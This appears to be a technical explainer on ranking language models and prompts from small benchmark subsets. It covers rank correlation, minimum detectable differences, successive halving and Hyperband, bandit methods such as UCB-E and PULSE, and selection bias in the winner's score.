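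Models of similar size are harder to rank. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), tuned to follow instructions. Most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method had an MDAD of at least 5 points, and 51% of the pairs of models were no more than 5 points apart. Even with 1,000 items, most methods had an MDAD of 2 points, which left 21% of the pairs too close to rank reliably.

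A 25-item subset gets fewer than 51% of the pairs wrong. It is right 80% of the time for pairs whose gap equals its MDAD and, if ties are split evenly, about half the time for pairs with almost no gap. If the gaps of the close pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 5 points, the subset would put about a third of those pairs in the wrong order. The developer can't tell which ones from the subset scores alone.

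The same pattern explains why Yotam Perlitz and colleagues found in their study of HELM that the top of a ranking stabilizes after relatively few items. The best of the 8B models leads two-thirds of the others by more than 5 points, so most of its comparisons are easy even with 25 items. For a mid-ranked model, only a third of comparisons are that easy. The top model can therefore be clearly ahead of most others while its order relative to the runner-up is still uncertain.

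### Rank correlation and the spread of the field

Kendall's tau combines all these pairs into one number. If a subset orders a share A of the pairs correctly and there are no ties, tau is A − (1 − A), or 2A − 1. A is an average over easy and hard pairs, so it depends on how many of each the comparison includes. Adding a few very weak models raises tau without making the subset better at separating the strong ones.

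The size of this effect is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose the full scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the subset measures the gap between any two candidates with a normal error of standard deviation s. The true gap between two randomly chosen candidates then has standard deviation √2σ. Plot each pair as a point, with its true gap on one axis and its error on the other, each divided by its own standard deviation. The points form a round cloud. The subset reverses a pair when the error has the opposite sign to the gap and is larger, and those points lie in two wedges of the cloud. The width of the wedges depends only on the ratio √2σ/s. Their share of the full circle is the share of pairs in the wrong order, which gives

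tau = (2/π) × arctan(√2σ/s)

An MDAD of 4.4 points corresponds to s = 4.4/0.8416, or about 5.2 points. The table shows the results of using a subset with this MDAD to rank fields with different spreads.

| Standard deviation of full scores | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 0.81 | 90% |
| 6 points | 0.65 | 82% |
| 3 points | 0.43 | 72% |
| 1 point | 0.17 | 58% |

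The measurement is equally precise in every row. Tau falls because more of the pairs are close.

Yauney and colleagues found a real case of this. With 10 items chosen by Anchor Points, the MDAD was about 6 points on both benchmarks, but tau was 0.73 on BIG-bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA. The models' scores ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-bench Hard but only from 21% to 45% on GPQA. Under the formula, those tau values correspond to standard deviations of about 11 and 4 points, which fit the two ranges well.

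Tau can also fail to distinguish two methods on the same benchmark. With 10 items from MMLU-Pro, tinyBenchmarks and uniform random sampling had the same tau, though random sampling had a much higher MDAD. This can happen when one method does better on moderately close pairs but worse on distant ones, and the differences cancel out in the average.

### High correlations in three later studies

In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) compressed four benchmarks by leaving out questions whose text was too similar to one they had kept. They compared rankings of 66 models using Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary correlation calculated on ranks. The correlation averaged 0.978 for subsets of about 231 items, 0.920 for 68 items and 0.672 for 11.

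For normally distributed scores, even a Spearman correlation of 0.978 corresponds to a tau of only about 0.87, which would leave about 6% of the 2,145 pairs, or nearly 140, in the wrong order. Errors also occur at the top of the ranking. Kjorvezir and colleagues compared the top five models on the subset with the top five on the full benchmark, dividing the number of models in both lists by the number in either. The result averaged 0.684 at the mildest compression, which corresponds to about four shared models, and 0.292 at the most severe, which corresponds to two or three.

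The benchmarks Kjorvezir and colleagues used also differ in how widely models' scores vary. Scores on the full benchmark ranged from 57% to 95% for IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and from 17% to 80% for GPQA. The IFEval subsets were larger, averaging 79 items against 45 for GPQA, but their rankings matched the full ones slightly less well, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.79 against 0.82. The narrower range of scores is probably part of the reason, though Kjorvezir and colleagues also point to small benchmarks and coarse scoring. Random subsets of the same size generally did as well or slightly better, so the choice of items doesn't explain the high correlations.

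The most recent models are in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026). Its 240 tasks test how an agent behaves in a team, for example whether it shares information or refuses an unsafe request. The researchers tested 19 models, six of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 25 candidates. Their 40-task version has a tau of 0.94 with the full ranking, but they chose the tasks using the same 25 candidates. When they chose tasks using half the candidates and ranked the other half, tau was 0.89. Random subsets of 40 tasks reached 0.88.

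The full scores run from 19.1 to 82.2, and 33 of the 300 pairs are within 3.5 points of each other. If a subset ordered the other 267 pairs correctly and the developer tossed a coin for each of the 33, 16.5 pairs would be wrong on average, and tau would be 1 − 2 × 16.5/300 = 0.89. A developer could therefore get the same tau as the chosen subset without learning anything about the close pairs.

Those close pairs are concentrated at the top of the ranking. The best seven candidates score between 74.5 and 82.2, and 15 of the 21 pairs among them are within 3.5 points. Ordering those 15 pairs at random would give a tau of only 0.29 among these seven.

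Real subsets do better than that on some close pairs and occasionally misorder wider ones. In the published scores, each one-point range of gaps between close candidates contains about ten pairs. If the errors in these gaps are normal with standard deviation s, the expected number of reversed pairs is about 10 × 0.4 × s. A tau of 0.88 means 18 reversed pairs, so s is about 4.5 points and the MDAD is roughly 4. Even on the full benchmark, the order of many close pairs is uncertain. The 95% interval on each score extends about 3 to 5 points either way, and tau between the rankings on the 160 public tasks and the 80 private ones is 0.87.

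*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) tested 18 audio models on about 16,000 items from 40 tasks, which took about 1,520 GPU-hours and $2,400 in fees. It compared ten ways of choosing a subset, each time using 12 models to choose the items and the other six to test the result. With 50 items, scores from the best method had a Pearson correlation of 0.934 with the full scores. This measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, so models far from the average influence it most.

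Kendall's tau for the same subsets was 0.80. Six models make 15 pairs, so on average about 1.5 pairs were in the wrong order. Random subsets of 50 items had a Pearson correlation of 0.856 and a tau of 0.69, which means about 2.3 pairs were in the wrong order.

Gan and colleagues give full scores for seven of the 18 models. The top three score 58.9%, 57.5% and 57.5%. The weakest scores 38.4% and alone accounts for about half the variance of the seven scores. If a subset swapped the top model's score with that of one of the next two, and the fourth-place model's score with the fifth's, its Pearson correlation with the full scores would still be 0.99.

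Their results also show how quickly a ranking settles as the number of items grows.

| Items | Tau, random subsets | Tau, best method | Pairs wrong out of 15, random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1.1 |

Increasing the number of random items from 50 to 200 halves the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order, as the formula for tau predicts. When s is small compared with the spread, the share of pairs in the wrong order is roughly proportional to s, which is proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of items roughly halves the errors. The pairs still in doubt are increasingly those with the smallest gaps.

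### New items and single subtasks

A subset might predict rankings on the half of the benchmark it came from but not on new questions. Yauney and colleagues checked this by using their subsets to predict rankings on the other half. When they chose items from a benchmark as a whole, the MDAD rose by no more than half a point on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-bench Hard, but it rose more on GPQA, which has far fewer items.

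In a smaller experiment with 10 trials, they also chose subsets for each subtask separately. On MMLU-Pro, moving to the other half raised the MDAD by an average of 1.2 points for uniform random sampling, 1.1 for tinyBenchmarks and 0.4 for Anchor Points.

Random sampling can't overfit, so the increase in its error on new items must come from the size of the subtasks. Half of an average MMLU-Pro subtask is about 430 items, and a random sample of 100 covers nearly a quarter of them. The finite-population correction therefore lowers the sample's error on that half but not on new items, which makes the typical error about 27% larger on the other half. For a sample of 100 from half the whole benchmark, the difference is less than 2%.

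With 100 items per subtask, every method could reliably order models 5 points apart on the new half. About a third of the pairs of models with 6 to 8 billion parameters were less than 5 points apart, as were 36% of the pairs with about 70 billion, but only 7% of the pairs of one small and one large model. A subset can thus show that large models beat small ones without reliably ordering about a third of the pairs within each size class.

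A good ranking of models also doesn't show where each model is weak. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores and Rankings*, sorted the items of eight multilingual benchmarks into groups by the ability they test. In each test they ranked about a dozen models, held out from a pool of about 40. Random subsets with 10% of the items gave an average rank correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking, but identified only 41% of each model's three weakest groups. The overall ranking uses all the items in the subset, while a small group may have only one or two of them, or none.

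### Stronger models

The models in Yauney and colleagues' study are weak by current standards. The largest has 141 billion parameters, and the best score on MMLU-Pro was 59%. In Kjorvezir and colleagues' data, Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, scores 90% on a 1,000-item version.

The measured gap between two high-scoring models is less noisy because they make few mistakes and so can't disagree on many items. Models that score 90% and 88%, for example, can disagree on at most 22% of items. But gaps are also smaller near the top of the scale, where models have less room to differ. The MDAD could therefore fall while the share of pairs below it rises, so the leaderboard study's MDAD values for 100 or 250 items may not apply to strong models.

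Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the general pattern holds for 2026 models. Fourteen of their 19 models came out in September or October of that year, and the estimated MDAD of about 4 points for 40 random tasks is similar to the leaderboard figures for 50 to 100 items. The comparison is loose because Wu and colleagues ran each task three times and balanced the subset across eight kinds of teamwork, which both reduce noise.

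### A search makes its own field harder to rank

When a developer drops the weak candidates, the remaining ones are closer together. Suppose the full scores of 50 prompts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 points, and each prompt runs on the same 100 items, with an MDAD of 4.4. On average, the best prompt will be about 13.5 points above the mean but only 2.4 points ahead of the second best, and the top five will be within 5.5 points of each other.

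On a 100-item subset, the best of the 50 prompts will outscore an average one more than 99% of the time, so a developer can use the subset to remove the lower half with little risk of losing the best prompt. The best prompt will outscore the second best only 68% of the time, and ranking those two correctly 80% of the time would take about 340 items. The rank correlation (tau) is about 0.65 for all 50 prompts and 0.37 for the top five, even though every prompt ran on the same items.

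A subset's correlation with the full benchmark, measured on a varied leaderboard or in the first round of a search, poorly predicts how well the subset will rank candidates in the last round. A better check is to take candidates from an earlier search that used the full benchmark, keep only those that scored close to the winner, and count how often the subset puts them in the same order as the full benchmark did.

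Late candidates are often variations on the same prompt or model, so they may make many of the same mistakes. When the gap between two candidates halves, the developer needs four times as many items if the disagreement rate stays the same, but only twice as many if that rate halves too. But random variation in the answers keeps the disagreement rate above zero even for identical candidates, so the number of items needed grows without limit as the gap closes.

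Extra items are much more useful when run on the finalists than on candidates the developer could have dropped after 50 items, until the remaining gap between the finalists is too small to matter.

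## Giving more items to the survivors: successive halving and Hyperband

In successive halving, the developer tests every candidate on a few items, keeps the better half, tests those on twice as many items, and repeats until one candidate is left. Each stage therefore takes about the same number of evaluations. *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) analysed the method for bandit problems. Jamieson and Talwalkar applied it to hyperparameter tuning in 2016, with training as the limited resource, according to *An Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020).

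Schneider and colleagues use items instead. Their example has a benchmark of 80 items and a minimum of 10 per prompt.

| Stage | Prompts | Items per prompt | Calls if each stage starts afresh | Calls if earlier answers are reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 4 | 1 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | | | 320 | 200 |

Running all eight prompts in full would take 640 calls. With halving, the developer knows the winner after 160 calls, and the last stage uses another 40 to complete that prompt's full score. Splitting the 160 calls evenly would have given each prompt 20 items, while halving compares the two finalists on 40 items each.

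The same schedule works for the 50 prompts and 1,000 items of the first section. All 50 prompts run on 31 items, 25 go on to 62, 12 to 125, six to 250, three to 500 and one to 1,000. If earlier answers are reused, this takes about 5,080 calls, compared with 7,250 for the screen that cut straight from 50 prompts to five.

Cutting fewer prompts at the start is also safer. Suppose, as before, that the prompts' full scores have a standard deviation of 6 points and that 100 items give an MDAD of 4.4. Under a normal approximation, the best prompt is in the top half after 31 items about 97% of the time, but it is among the top five after 50 items only about 70% of the time. Later cuts can also eliminate the best prompt, but by then each prompt has been tested on more items, and a prompt that beats the best one is usually nearly as good.

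### The risk at the first cut

Ten items are very few for comparing two good prompts. Suppose prompt A scores 5 percentage points higher than prompt B and they disagree on 20% of items. Then A alone is right on 12.5% of items and B alone on 7.5%. On ten shared items drawn from a large benchmark, the number of disagreements follows a binomial distribution, and A is the correct one in each disagreement with probability 0.125/0.2 = 0.625.

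For example, the two prompts disagree on exactly two of the ten items 30.2% of the time. In those cases A wins both with probability 0.625² = 0.39, they win one each with probability 0.47, and B wins both with probability 0.14. Adding up the results for every number of disagreements from zero to ten gives the following:

- A is ahead 49% of the time.
- The two are tied 28% of the time.
- B is ahead 23% of the time.

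If the developer kept only one of the two and broke ties with a coin toss, A would survive 63% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

The first stage of the schedule is more forgiving than that, because it keeps four of the eight prompts. A good prompt is eliminated only if at least four of the other seven finish ahead of it or win a tie for the last place. If four or more of them are much worse, ten items will usually be enough to keep it in. Survival is less certain when the prompts are close in accuracy. If A is 5 points better than each of the other seven, and every pair disagrees on about 20% of items, A survives the first cut about 68% of the time, by the normal approximation. Starting with 20 items raises that to about 74%, and 40 items to about 82%. Eliminating A in this case lowers the accuracy of the final choice by at most 5 points, since the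 other seven prompts are equally good.

### How the error depends on the gaps

Karnin and colleagues proved an upper limit on how often successive halving picks the wrong candidate. Number the n candidates from best to worst by their true scores, and let Δᵢ be the gap between the best and the i-th, written as a fraction, so that 5 points is 0.05. With a total budget of T calls,

chance of error ≤ 3 log₂n × exp(−T/(8 H₂ log₂n))

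where H₂ is the largest value of i/Δᵢ² among the candidates from the second to the last.

Suppose m candidates enter a stage and each runs t items. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded numbers can stray from its expected value, a candidate whose true score is Δ below the best one's will finish ahead of it with probability at most exp(−tΔ²/2). The best candidate is eliminated only if at least half the field finishes ahead of it. The strongest quarter of the field may well do so, but at least another quarter must come from the remaining three-quarters, so at least a third of those weaker candidates must beat the best one. By Markov's inequality, the chance of that is at most three times the average of their individual chances of beating it.

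Each of these weaker candidates is at least as far behind as the one ranked i = m/4. Splitting the budget evenly over log₂n stages gives t = T/(m log₂n). Since m = 4i, the exponent −tΔ²/2 becomes −TΔᵢ²/(8i log₂n). Summing the risk over all stages gives the bound.

H₂ depends on both how close the rivals are and how many there are. Halving all the gaps quadruples H₂ and therefore the budget the search needs, as in a comparison of two candidates. A large group of weaker rivals can also require as large a budget as one strong rival. For example, the term for a runner-up 2 points behind is 2/0.02² = 5,000, and the term for a fiftieth candidate 10 points behind is 50/0.10² = 5,000.

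The formula shows how the required budget grows, but it is too loose to set one. With 50 prompts and a runner-up 2.4 points behind, H₂ is about 3,500. The bound on the error rate stays above 1 until T reaches about 440,000 calls, while running every prompt on all 1,000 items takes only 50,000. The estimates above suggest that the actual error rate is far lower. Karnin and colleagues also showed that, for a fixed budget, their result is within a very slowly growing factor (the logarithm of a logarithm) of the best that any method could guarantee.

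### Hyperband

A developer who uses successive halving has to decide how many candidates to start with. On a fixed budget, starting with more candidates means testing each on fewer items before the first cut, so more good ones are eliminated by chance. Starting with fewer makes the scores more reliable but may leave out the best prompt. The right number depends on how much the candidates differ in quality, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

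Hyperband, which Li and colleagues developed for hyperparameter tuning, avoids having to choose one starting point by running successive halving several times with different ones. Each run is called a *bracket*. The first bracket starts with many candidates on few items, and the last runs a few candidates on the whole benchmark without cuts. With 80 items, a minimum of 10 and halving at each cut, Schneider and colleagues' schedule has four brackets.

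| Bracket | First stage | Later stages | Calls with answers reused | Prompts run in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 prompts on 10 items | 4 on 20, 2 on 40, 1 on 80 | 200 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 on 20 | 3 on 40, 1 on 80 | 220 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 on 40 | 2 on 80 | 240 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 on 80 | none | 320 | 4 |
| Total | 22 prompts | | 980 | 8 |

Hyperband sets the number of starting prompts by giving every bracket the same budget before any reuse, here four full runs or 320 calls, and dividing it evenly among the bracket's stages. Bracket 2 has three stages, so each gets about 107 calls, enough to run 5.3 prompts on 20 items, which Hyperband rounds up to six. At the end, the developer compares the eight prompts that have run on all 80 items and picks the best.

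With the same 980 calls, the developer could have run the first bracket almost five times and tried 39 prompts instead of 22. That would have been better if ten items are enough for the first cut, but if they are too few, brackets 2 to 4 may find a good prompt that the first bracket would have eliminated. Even in the worst case, one of the four brackets starts with a suitable number of items, so the developer wastes at most about three-quarters of the budget on the others.

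Hyperband's hedging may be less valuable for items than for training, because the error of a random subset can be estimated from its size and the disagreement rate. A developer who has run a few dozen prompts on a few dozen items can estimate the spread of the scores and the noise, and use these estimates to choose a sensible first stage. Hyperband is more useful when the developer is starting a new task and has no such estimates.

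### Hyperband tested on prompts

Plain Hyperband picks the prompts that enter each bracket at random. Huang and colleagues point out that this ignores what earlier brackets have shown about which kinds of candidates do well. HbBoPs, a method from Schneider and colleagues, uses that information. It turns each prompt's instruction and worked examples into separate lists of numbers, and fits a statistical model that predicts the prompt's error rate from them. To fill a bracket, it picks each new prompt for the largest expected improvement over the best found so far, except that one time in ten it picks at random. It fits the model only to scores measured on the same number of items, using the largest number on which at least four prompts have run.

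The researchers tested this on the science exam ARC, the school mathematics set GSM8K and eight small language tasks, such as finding antonyms or counting objects. For each task, they combined five instructions with 50 sets of worked examples to make 250 prompts, and ran them on three older models: Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each method could make as many model calls as it takes to evaluate 25 prompts in full, a tenth of the number needed for all 250. They repeated every search 30 times.

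The table gives the chosen prompts' average error on separate test items, rescaled so that the best of the 250 prompts scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

| Method | Normalized test error |
|---|---|
| HbBoPs | 0.150 |
| Successive halving with a model that predicts prompt quality (TRIPLE-GSE) | 0.158 |
| Successive halving (TRIPLE-SH) | 0.159 |
| Best method that runs each prompt in full | 0.185 |
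| Random search, with each prompt run in full | 0.214 |

For a task where the best prompt gets 20% of items wrong and the worst gets 60% wrong, these figures correspond to error rates of 26.0%, 26.3%, 26.4%, 27.4% and 28.6%. Most of the improvement over random search comes from using fewer items for weak prompts, which successive halving already does. HbBoPs's final lead over the two successive halving methods was not statistically significant on the test items. On the validation items used for the search, HbBoPs was significantly better than TRIPLE-GSE but not significantly better than plain successive halving.

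HbBoPs has a clearer advantage early in the search. After a quarter of the budget, its average error was about 24% lower than that of successive halving and 35% lower than that of the best full-evaluation method. A developer with only enough calls for two or three full evaluations per hundred prompts has more reason to use HbBoPs than one with a larger budget.

Results for single tasks vary much more than the averages. With Mistral 7B on ARC, successive halving had a lower test error than HbBoPs (0.016 versus 0.096), but with Llama 3 8B on unscrambling words, its error was higher (0.678 versus 0.489).

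Successive halving did this well even though its first stage tests each prompt on very few items. Schneider and colleagues give that number as the budget divided by n log₂n, where n is the number of prompts. With 250 prompts, each would get about 17 of GSM8K's 1,319 validation items before the first cut. On the object-counting task, which has only 140 validation items, each would get fewer than two. Yet on that task, the prompts that successive halving chose had slightly lower validation errors than HbBoPs's for two of the three models. One likely reason is that a pool of 250 similar prompts contains many good ones, so losing the best in the first round does little harm as long as some of the others survive.

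The budget also limited Hyperband's hedging. On GSM8K, Hyperband has eight brackets, and by the published formula, a budget of 25 full evaluations covers roughly the first five, so the search would have run out of calls before completing any bracket that starts with a quarter or more of the items. On the smallest tasks, the same budget covers all the brackets with some left over.

Schneider and colleagues also measured how much each part of HbBoPs contributes. They started with a search that used the prediction model but ran every prompt on all the items. Replacing this with Hyperband and random prompts lowered the validation error by 47% at half the budget, but by only 11% at the full budget. Adding the prediction model back lowered the error by a further 21% at half the budget and 31% at the full budget. Small subsets therefore help most when few calls are available, while predicting which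 prompts to try continues to help at larger budgets.

### Three details that affect the result

Hyperband as first designed returns the configuration with the lowest error seen at any stage, which is a bad rule when the stages differ in the number of items. A prompt that is right 70% of the time will get all of its first ten items right about 3% of the time. Once a prompt has done so, no other can overtake it, even by scoring 80% on the whole benchmark. Schneider and colleagues found that the search soon stopped improving under this rule. It kept finding better prompts when they instead returned the best prompt among those evaluated on the most items, and the difference was highly significant on both validation and test items. The next section covers the bias that comes from choosing a high score on few items.

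The second detail is whether each stage's subset contains the previous one. If it does, a prompt that goes from 10 items to 20 needs only ten new answers. Drawing a new subset for each stage made the search much worse, probably mainly because a search that needs a full set of new answers at every stage gets through fewer prompts. Reusing answers saves 23% in the 80-item schedule, less than the factor of about two that Schneider and colleagues mention, because the last bracket has no earlier answers to reuse. In a single bracket with many stages, the saving approaches half.

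The drawback of reusing answers is that early luck carries over. Suppose a prompt with a true accuracy of 60% gets nine of its first ten items right. After ten more items, it will have about 15 of 20 right, or 75%. On 20 fresh items, it would average 60%, and the developer would be more likely to drop it. But 20 fresh items require twice as many new answers as ten, and a developer who can run that many could add them to the first ten and score the prompt on 30 items. Early luck no longer matters once the prompt has been run on the whole benchmark.

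The third detail is whether all the prompts in a stage are tested on the same items. Going by the formulas for paired comparisons, this should help. On average it did, but the effect was small and not statistically significant when the subsets were nested. With subsets that weren't nested, sharing items made a significant difference on the validation set but not on the test set. The prompts' results on individual items may have differed too often for sharing to help much. Sharing requires no extra evaluations, though, so there is little reason not to do it.

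### Dropping candidates one call at a time

Successive halving drops candidates only at the end of a stage. If one prompt has failed the first eight items of a ten-item stage and another has passed all eight, the failing prompt's last two calls are probably wasted. Bandit methods can decide after every call which candidate to test next. When only the final choice matters, bandit theorists call the problem *best-arm identification*, where each "arm" is a candidate.

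Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, compared both approaches under the name TRIPLE. TRIPLE-SH uses successive halving, while TRIPLE-CR ("continuously reject") can drop a prompt after any call once the evidence against it is strong enough. They gave each method 30 prompts and 150 calls, an average of five per prompt, on 12 tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, and repeated each search 20 times.

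With 150 calls split equally over five phases, TRIPLE-SH tests each of 30 prompts on a single item in the first phase, then drops half of them. In the last phase, the two remaining prompts get 15 calls each. Even so, with GPT-3.5, the prompts it chose were on average 15% more accurate than those chosen by testing every prompt on five items, and TRIPLE-CR's were 12% more accurate. With Llama 2, the gains were 15% for TRIPLE-SH and 16% for TRIPLE-CR. Both methods also beat UCB, a common bandit method designed to maximize the total score over the whole search, by 3% to 7%.

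Dropping prompts after every call had no consistent advantage over waiting for the end of a phase. Among the four methods that ignore the prompts' wording, successive halving ranked above TRIPLE-CR on three of the four models tested. The advantage of both over an even split shrinks as the budget grows. In a test with GPT-3.5, all the methods did about equally well at 30 calls per prompt, because that was enough for any of them to find a good prompt.

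A method called UCB-E takes another approach and never formally drops a candidate. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, adapted it to benchmarks. After every call, it gives each candidate an optimistic score:

average so far + √(a/number of items run)

The candidate with the highest optimistic score next runs an item chosen at random from those it hasn't run yet. The constant a controls how much the score favors candidates that have run few items, and Zhou and colleagues set it to 1.

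Suppose prompt A has 40 right out of 50, B has 14 out of 20 and C has 5 out of 10. Their optimistic scores are 0.80 + 0.14 = 0.94, 0.70 + 0.22 = 0.92 and 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82, so A runs next. If A keeps getting 80% right, it runs until it reaches 66 items, when its score falls below B's. If A and B stay at 80% and 70%, C won't run again until B has run 75 items and A has finished a 1,000-item benchmark. UCB-E has in effect dropped C but can return to it if A and B get worse, whereas successive halving would drop C permanently.

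Zhou and colleagues replayed stored results from six collections, each with 103 to 205 candidates and 784 to 1,546 items. They measured the difficulty of each collection by H₁, the sum of 1/Δ² over all candidates except the best, where Δ is a candidate's gap in score from the best. Ten candidates one percentage point behind the best would give an H₁ of 100,000. H₁ was 107,445 for 205 prompts on GSM8K but 966 for 154 models on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers in which GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the clear winner. Removing GPT-4 Turbo from the candidates raised H₁ to 4,462.

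On that harder version of AlpacaEval, UCB-E picked a correct winner in all 50 trials after running 8% of the combinations of model and item. Methods that chose combinations at random needed 80% to 90%. Across the six collections, the share needed to reach this level rose with H₁, from just under 5% to more than 20%. A choice counted as correct if the candidate was within a small margin of the best or statistically indistinguishable from it, with several versions of each rule. That definition is reasonable for a developer, but it makes the task easier than finding the exact winner. The experiment compared UCB-E only with methods that don't adapt to the results, so it doesn't show whether UCB-E is better than successive halving.

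With m candidates, UCB-E also has a guaranteed chance of success of at least 1 − 2Tm × exp(−(T − m)/(18H₁)), provided that the developer sets a to a value that depends on H₁, which is unknown at the start. Like the bound for successive halving, this one is very loose. On the easiest of the six collections, it is far below zero even after every model has run every item.

### Predicting the missing answers during the search

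When many candidates run the same benchmark, their results follow patterns. For example, two prompts that agree on 50 items will probably agree on most of the others. Zhou and colleagues' second method, UCB-E-LRF, uses these patterns to predict each missing mark, includes the predictions in the candidate's average, and tests the items whose predictions are least certain. On the hardest collections, it needed fewer tests than UCB-E, by about 10% of the number in a full evaluation. On easy ones, it needed more, by 2% to 3% of that number, partly because it starts by running 5% of all the tests at random to learn the patterns.

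If the predictions are wrong, though, the search may choose the wrong candidate. Suppose a model has run 20 of 100 items and got 14 right, and it is predicted to get 64 of the other 80 right. Its estimated score is then 78%. If it would really get only 56 of those 80 right, its true score is 70%, and the search may choose it over a better model.

*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) corrects for this with a method called PULSE. Each time a model runs a new item, chosen at random from those it hasn't run, PULSE compares the real mark with the prediction and multiplies the difference by the number of items that were still missing. In the example, the real marks are on average 0.1 lower than the predictions, so multiplying by 80 takes eight right answers off the total on average and brings the average estimate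 back to 70%. Any single correction is very noisy, so PULSE averages many of them. It also gives the predictions less weight when they have matched the real marks poorly.

PULSE chooses the next model much as UCB-E does, but good predictions make its estimates more precise after the same number of calls. In tests with 2,200 models and six benchmarks, it needed up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time. Unlike UCB-E, it requires a table of earlier models' results on the same items.

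### Choosing between stages and single calls

Standard bandit theory treats each candidate's results as independent of the others', but *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) notes that two models' results on the same benchmark item are correlated. UCB-E doesn't benefit from this correlation because it draws separate items for each candidate, whereas a stage of successive halving can use the same items for every candidate. LUCB, a bandit method the paper describes, tests the current leader and its strongest challenger at each step, so it could easily give both the same item.

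Developers may also want something other than the single best candidate. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) treats each way of assigning models to the parts of an agent as a candidate, so an agent with three parts and five models to choose from has 125 candidates. Depending on which of its three bandit methods is used, the software searches for the best combination, one within a set margin of the best, or every combination above a required score. The last two searches can take far fewer evaluations if several combinations are nearly tied for best, because they don't have to determine which of those is better.

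Deciding after every call is slow. The six-stage schedule for 50 prompts needs about 5,080 calls, which would take about seven hours if each call took five seconds and the developer waited for every result before choosing the next test. In successive halving, all the calls in a stage can run at the same time, so with enough capacity the six stages would take about 30 seconds. Zhou and colleagues compromised by running 32 items at a time. Batches of one gave better choices, especially on the harder collections, and batches of 128 gave much worse ones.

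Schneider and colleagues saw little to gain from the more complicated versions of Hyperband that evaluate many candidates in parallel, because a prompt's items can all run at the same time, and evaluating the prompt takes little longer than one call. Those versions were designed for training runs, where a single configuration can occupy a machine for days.

No schedule can do much to separate nearly equal finalists. Ling and colleagues observe that fixed-budget methods move calls between candidates without reducing the total, and that separating close models may take almost the whole benchmark. In the 80-item schedule, two finalists that are one point apart and disagree on 20% of items would have less than a 60% chance of being ranked correctly after 40 items. The developer can run both on the remaining 40, which adds 40 calls, or choose either one and lose at most one point.

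## Picking a winner on few items

A candidate's subset score is its full score plus an error that depends on which items the developer drew. Picking the top scorer favors both good candidates and lucky ones, so the winner's subset score overstates its full score on average, even though every score was unbiased before the developer compared them. Statisticians call this *selection bias*. It grows with the number of candidates, and developers with the most candidates also have the most reason to use small subsets.

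### How far the winner's score is off

Suppose a developer tests 50 equally good prompts on the same 100 random items from a large benchmark. On the full benchmark, each prompt has 70% accuracy, and for any two prompts, one is right and the other wrong on 15% of items. Each prompt's score on the 100 items has a standard error of 4.6 points. Much of that error is common to all the prompts because they share items, so it doesn't affect which one wins. The rest is specific to each prompt. The difference between two prompts' scores has a variance of 0.15/100, and each prompt contributes half of it, so the prompt-specific error has a standard deviation of √(0.075/100), or 2.74 points.

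The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is about 2.25 × 2.74 = 6.2 points too high. On average, the developer sees 76% for a prompt that is right 70% of the time. The ordinary 95% interval around the winner's score misses the true 70% nearly 30% of the time, because its formula is valid only if the developer picked the prompt before seeing any scores.

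Selection bias can also make a useless change look like progress. If the current prompt is also right 70% of the time, the best of the 50 new ones will score about 6 points higher on average, and the difference in its favor will be significant in a paired test at the 5% level about 31% of the time. With a single new prompt, that would happen 2.5% of the time.

The table gives the average overstatement, in points, for other numbers of candidates and items, with the same accuracy and disagreement rate.

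| Equally good candidates | 50 items | 100 items | 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 12.6 | 8.9 | 4.4 |

The overstatement grows by less than half when the number of candidate prompts rises from 50 to 1,000, and it halves when the number of items quadruples. Luck also has a larger effect when the prompts disagree more often. At a disagreement rate of 30%, the overstatement for 50 prompts and 100 items is 8.7 points. If each prompt ran on its own random items, the overstatement would be 10.3 points, because the winner would also depend on which prompts drew easier items.

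### An overstated score is not always a bad choice

In the example, all 50 prompts are equally good, so the developer loses nothing by picking the one with the luckiest score. The regret is zero, even though the overstatement is as large as it can be for that amount of noise.

Now suppose that the prompts' true scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the noise stays the same. The subset scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 2.74²) = 4.1 points, and the winner is about 9.1 points above their average. Of that lead, 3²/(3² + 2.74²) = 55%, or 5.0 points, is real, and the other 4.2 points are luck. The best prompt is on average 6.7 points above the mean, so the regret is 1.8 points.

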